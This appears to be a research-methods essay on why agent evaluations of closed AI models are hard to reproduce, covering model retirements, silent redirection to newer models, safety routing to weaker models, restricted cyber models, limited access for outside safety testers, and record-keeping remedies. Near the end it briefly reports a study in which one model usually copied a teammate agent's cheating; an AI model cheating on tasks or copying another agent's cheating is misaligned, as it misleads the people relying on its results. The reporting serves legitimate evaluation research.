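Longer notice seems to help projects switch before a shutdown. Anthropic gave 60 to 114 days' notice for its models, and 89% of the switches came after the shutdown. OpenAI gave a year's notice for its Assistants API, and about 13% came after. However, the Assistants API was a whole interface, and replacing it took more planning than changing a model's name. Research code may be in a worse position than Kim's projects, all of which someone eventually updated.

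Changing the model name in an old program is not always enough to get it working. Kim found that some replacement models rejected settings the old ones had accepted, such as a limit on output length. Kapoor and colleagues had the same problem without changing models. Several of HAL's scaffolds broke when OpenAI stopped accepting the "stop" argument for o3 and o4-mini.

Anthropic removed temperature and two related settings from the version of its API dated October 21, 2026. Requests that include temperature now return an error. Older versions of the API also reject any non-default temperature for Claude 4.7 and later models. Researchers can therefore no longer use recent Claude models to test how temperature affects an agent. Google deprecated the same three settings in July.

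In about 8% of the genuine switches that Kim's coders checked by hand, the program had hidden the failure instead of showing an error message. One app that identified dog breeds answered "Golden Retriever" every time after its model disappeared. A scaffold could similarly treat the error as an empty reply and continue. The benchmark would then record a failed task, and the model would seem to have become worse. Kapoor and colleagues warn that scaffolds can fail silently and make agents' scores too low.

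### When the name stays the same

Sometimes an old model's name keeps working but leads to a different model. Google shut down Gemini 3 Pro Preview on March 9, 2026, eleven days after announcing the date, and redirected its name to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Anyone who reran a Gemini 3 Pro test under the old name after that would have measured the newer model.

On October 8, Google also began sending requests for Gemini 3.5 Flash to Gemini 3.6 Flash and requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gemini 3.7 Flash had been available for only eight weeks. Google announced the changes in its release notes, but a researcher who reruns an old script without reading the notes could easily miss the substitution.

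Other changes are unannounced, such as the replaced parameters and the resellers' differences in precision that Kapoor and colleagues found. Repeating a fixed set of tasks before and after an experiment can reveal such a change, but only if it is large. With Fable 5.2, a check that reliably detects a 10-point drop would cost about $1,900, more than the $1,200 experiment described earlier.

Researchers usually protect against this by requesting a dated snapshot, a version the provider promises not to change. Starace requested snapshots of Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5. The other two Claude models in that study have no date in their names, but Anthropic treats each name as a fixed version. Google offers no fixed version of its preview models, so Starace could not pin Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and lists this as a risk to reproducibility. Providers can also retire a snapshot. In a few of Kim's cases,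 a program broke because it used a dated name that the developer had chosen for reproducibility. For research, a broken program is still better than unknowingly getting results from the wrong model.

### Studying why a result holds

Through an API, researchers can learn a lot about what causes a model's behavior, because they control everything the model reads. Sinha and colleagues planted errors in a model's history to test whether old mistakes lead to new ones. This method works with any API that lets the researcher write the model's earlier replies.

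Other experiments need more than the text a model returns. Gumaan measured the probability a model gave to repeating a failed tool call, which requires access to the model's token probabilities. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* measured activity inside the network, which requires access to the model's parameters. A researcher with only an API can show that a closed model copies its mistakes, but can't trace the copying to a part of the network.

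Providers also withhold information about reasoning. Kapoor and colleagues note that OpenAI does not disclose how many tokens its low, medium and high reasoning settings allow. If GPT-5 does better at high effort, outsiders can't relate the gain to a specific token limit. If a provider also hides the text of the reasoning, outsiders can't tell whether an agent misunderstood the task or understood it but chose the wrong action.

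When a provider retires a model, researchers may never be able to establish why an earlier test of it failed. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (Sarkar, 2026) tested how consistently models extract rules from written instructions. One DeepSeek model failed in all 27 logged attempts, which Sarkar first attributed to the model being inaccessible. Sarkar later suspected that the test program had stopped waiting too soon, but could not check because the provider had by then retired the model.

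### What providers allow researchers to build

Anyone can build a new scaffold around a closed model, but training the model itself is becoming harder. OpenAI is ending the service that lets customers fine-tune some of its models through the API. It closed the service to organisations that had never used it in May 2026, and existing customers can't start new training jobs from January 6, 2027. Models that customers have already fine-tuned will work only until OpenAI shuts down the models they are based on.

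A common alternative is to train a small open-weight model on a closed model's output. A 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement forbids customers from using output to develop AI models that compete with OpenAI's products, with some exceptions. Anthropic's Commercial Terms, as quoted in ConductAtlas' *Provision record*, ban using its services to train competing models without its approval, as do its *K12 terms* for schools.

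It is unclear which research models compete with these companies. Han and colleagues used Claude as one of the teachers for their bug-fixing agents. Claude also fixes bugs, but a free model with 4 billion parameters is hardly a commercial rival. A group that wants to publish such a model can ask the company for approval or use an open-weight teacher whose licence allows it. Xiao and colleagues showed that using an open-weight teacher can work when they trained Qwen3.5-9B with help from another Qwen model.

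OpenAI's *Business terms* also forbid customers from trying to discover the underlying components of its services. Depending on how OpenAI interprets this, it could cover estimating a model's number of parameters from its behaviour. Such estimates would let researchers compare closed models by size rather than by price or tier.

### Models that money cannot buy

Some models are unavailable even to researchers who could pay for them. In April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. The later Claude Mythos 5 is available only to approved customers, according to endoflife.date, a community-run site that tracks software.

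Other companies have similar restrictions on models for security work. OpenAI's *Changelog* describes two access tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, for approved defenders working on systems they have permission to test. OpenAI tells users of GPT-6 Cyber, released in November 2026, to complete the Daybreak setup first. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* list a version of Gemini 4 Argon with fewer restrictions on cybersecurity work, but only for approved customers.

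These limits have a safety purpose, since the same model could help an attacker. But they also mean that only approved groups can check a published result about such a model. OpenAI will shut down GPT-5.5 Cyber Preview in February 2027 and recommends replacing it with "the most capable cyber model available to you". Two groups with different levels of access could follow this advice and test different models.

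Access can also depend on past use. In September 2026, Google limited its Gemini 2.5 models to people who had actively used them before. A team that published results with Gemini 2.5 Pro can probably still repeat them, but researchers new to the model can't check those results by running it themselves. Google did this to keep enough capacity for existing users and new applications, so it probably didn't intend the effect on research.

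### When another model answers some of the requests

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public in June 2026 with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. A score for Fable 5 can therefore be partly a score for the other model. Suppose that the safeguards redirect a share *q* of single-question tasks, and that the success rates are *p*₁ for the strong model and *p*₂ for the weak one. If the redirected questions are as hard as the rest, the measured score is

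(1 − *q*)*p*₁ + *q**p*₂,

which is *q*(*p*₁ − *p*₂) below the strong model's true score. With 5% of the questions redirected and a gap of 30 points between the models, the error is only 1.5 points.

Agents are more exposed to redirection because each rollout contains many requests. If the safeguards redirect each request with probability *q*, the chance that a rollout of *n* requests includes at least one reply from the weaker model is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*. For *q* = 1% and *n* = 50, that is 39%. One weak reply doesn't necessarily ruin a rollout, but it can introduce a mistake that the strong model has to repair. When SWE-bench's maintainers made GPT-5 mini share rollouts with the weaker GPT-5 nano, the pair solved fewer tasks than the average of the two working alone.

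Safeguards respond to the content of a request, so they might redirect hardly any requests on an ordinary bug-fixing benchmark but a large share on a security benchmark. The model would then seem especially weak at security, and an outsider might be unable to tell how much of that weakness came from the safeguards. Safeguards could also distort comparisons between scaffolds, because a scaffold that asks the model to look for dangerous commands might trigger them more often than one that doesn't.

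If the provider reports which model wrote each reply, researchers can count the affected rollouts. Deleting these rollouts would leave an unrepresentative set of tasks, so it is better to report how many there are and give the score with and without them. The score that includes them is the right one for a company that wants to know how well the product works, since its own requests will go through the same safeguards.

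### The position of outside safety testers

A few organisations test models for dangerous abilities before release, when other researchers have no access. The July 2026 Axios article *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reports that some now get days with a model instead of weeks. They often share one API endpoint with other testers, and its usage limits prevent large or thorough tests.

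Limits on access time and capacity can make a test much less precise. A tester who could run 1,600 rollouts in each of two conditions over three weeks would reliably detect a difference of 5 points. With only three days, the tester could run about 230 per condition, and the smallest difference they could reliably detect would rise to 13 points. If they also had to share the endpoint equally with three others, they could run only about 57 per condition, enough to detect a difference of 26 points. More money wouldn't help, because the company sets both limits.

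Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that companies give access voluntarily, so testers have to "stay on their good side". Chan thinks the short testing periods and limited access result from this dependence. The dependence could also make testers reluctant to publish criticism, though Axios gives no example of a company cutting off a tester for doing so.

Some tests would be difficult even with unlimited access. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, described a request for a benchmark in which models have to exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. He said that one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000 and that the Russian and North Korean governments also bid for them. At those prices, ten flaws would cost $500,000 to $1 million, not including the cost of running any agents.

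Marius Hobbhahn, head of the testing organisation Apollo Research, argues that a harmful model could already do damage during training or internal tests. He and some other evaluators want outside testing to begin well before release. That would give testers more time but make them more dependent on the company, because companies never release most training versions of a model.

### Records that outlast the model

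Good records let other people check part of a result after the model is no longer available. Even if nobody can produce new rollouts, anyone can regrade the old ones or look for errors in the analysis. Salunkhe and colleagues released the files from RECLAIM's runs for this reason, and they describe the grading, but not the rollouts, as reproducible.

Sarkar's study shows how much researchers can learn from saved records. It ranked eight models by how consistently they extracted the same rules, and within ten weeks the service hosting them had withdrawn four. Sarkar had saved most of the raw outputs, however, and could still test the ranking. Switching between two reasonable ways of combining repeated measurements changed the results for four of the eight models and shifted the main finding by 7 percentage points. When Sarkar repeatedly resampled the prompts, the worst model stayed last in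 99% of the samples, but the top model stayed first in only 68%.

*AstaBench* (Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues, 2025) has one of the most complete sets of safeguards. It tested 57 agents on more than 2,400 problems from scientific research, including finding papers, analysing data and running experiments. The team published the logs of every experiment and the exact versions of the code. Their search tool returns only papers from before a fixed date, so later agents search the same literature as earlier ones.

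They also grouped the agents by how much of each one other people can inspect:

- open code with an open-weight model
- open code with a closed model
- closed code with an API
- closed code that people can use only through a website or app.

A separate label shows whether an agent used the benchmark's standard tools or its own. These labels help readers judge how well they could check a score. Bragg and colleagues saved the closed agents' answers so other people can repeat the grading, but those people can't try the agents on new questions. Their charts also mark models that had no dated version.

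In 2025, agents using open-weight models performed much worse than those using closed models. Among agents with open code, the best with a closed model scored 53.0%, while the best with an open-weight model scored 11.1%. Open-weight models are now only months behind closed ones by most measures, so the gap is probably much smaller.

Because prices change, AstaBench calculates every agent's cost from one frozen price list. If Bragg and colleagues update the list, they recalculate the old results too, so costs stay comparable over time. The list includes discounts for repeated text but not for slower service or bulk jobs. The calculated costs may differ from what a new researcher would pay.

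*What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026) scored eight papers on agent benchmarks and four on older kinds of benchmark. None of the eight agent papers reported what it cost to run the models. Seven gave only part of the information needed to reconstruct the scaffold, and the eighth, SWE-bench, scored zero because it came out before such scaffolds existed. The audit recommends publishing a digest, a short code calculated from the scaffold's files that changes if the files do. A digest can confirm that two groups used the same scaffold, but the second group still needs the files to run it.

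*Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 systems that carry out parts of scientific research. It found public code for 83% of them, but the random seeds or rollout records needed to reproduce a run for only 38%. For a closed model, the records matter more than the seeds, because a seed is useless once the provider withdraws the model.

These remedies cost little compared with the experiments. Scaffolds already keep the history of each rollout, and providers report the tokens for every call. A useful minimum would be to publish the full rollouts, the model's exact name, the provider, the dates of the runs, all settings, and separate counts of new input, repeated input and output tokens. Researchers sometimes have to remove private data or answers to a secret test first, but that rarely justifies releasing nothing.

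### Adding an open-weight model

Records can't show how an agent would behave on a new task or with one instruction changed. To let others test such changes, the original researchers can repeat the main experiment on an open-weight model, which other people can still run after the closed model is withdrawn.

An open-weight model offers this protection only if someone keeps the parameters. All eight models in Sarkar's ranking were open, but Sarkar used them through a commercial service, and once half of the endpoints were gone, nobody could repeat the study as designed. Anyone who has the parameters can still run those models on other machines, although the results may differ somewhat.

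Such differences are the main objection to this remedy. Agents' scores already vary between identical runs, and different GPUs, serving software or numerical precision can add to the variation. In Sarkar's study, the sets of rules from two runs with identical requests to the same service overlapped by an average of 39% for the least consistent model and 96% for the most consistent.

Changes in hardware and software can affect an open-weight model's results, but this problem is at least as serious for closed models, which also run on changing hardware and software. With an open-weight model, researchers can measure the variation by running it on two kinds of hardware, and they can fix the numerical precision and software version. Salunkhe and colleagues published the exact version and server setup of each open-weight model they ran. A second group that gets a different success rate can then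 change one factor at a time to look for the cause, whereas with a closed model it could only ask the provider.

A more serious limit is that the open-weight model may behave differently from the closed one. Some scaffolds help one model and hurt another, and in Vaid's experiments GPT-5.6 Luna usually copied a teammate's cheating while Claude Opus 5.5 never did. A parallel run on an open-weight model lets others check the method, but it can't confirm the findings about the closed model.

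Repeating an experiment with a second model can still be good value. In the earlier $1,200 experiment, the final comparison took 400 rollouts with Claude Fable 5.2. Repeating them with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, at about 15 cents each, would add about $60. Anthropic has promised to keep Fable 5.2 available until at least November 9, 2027. After that, other researchers may be able to rerun only the DeepSeek rollouts.
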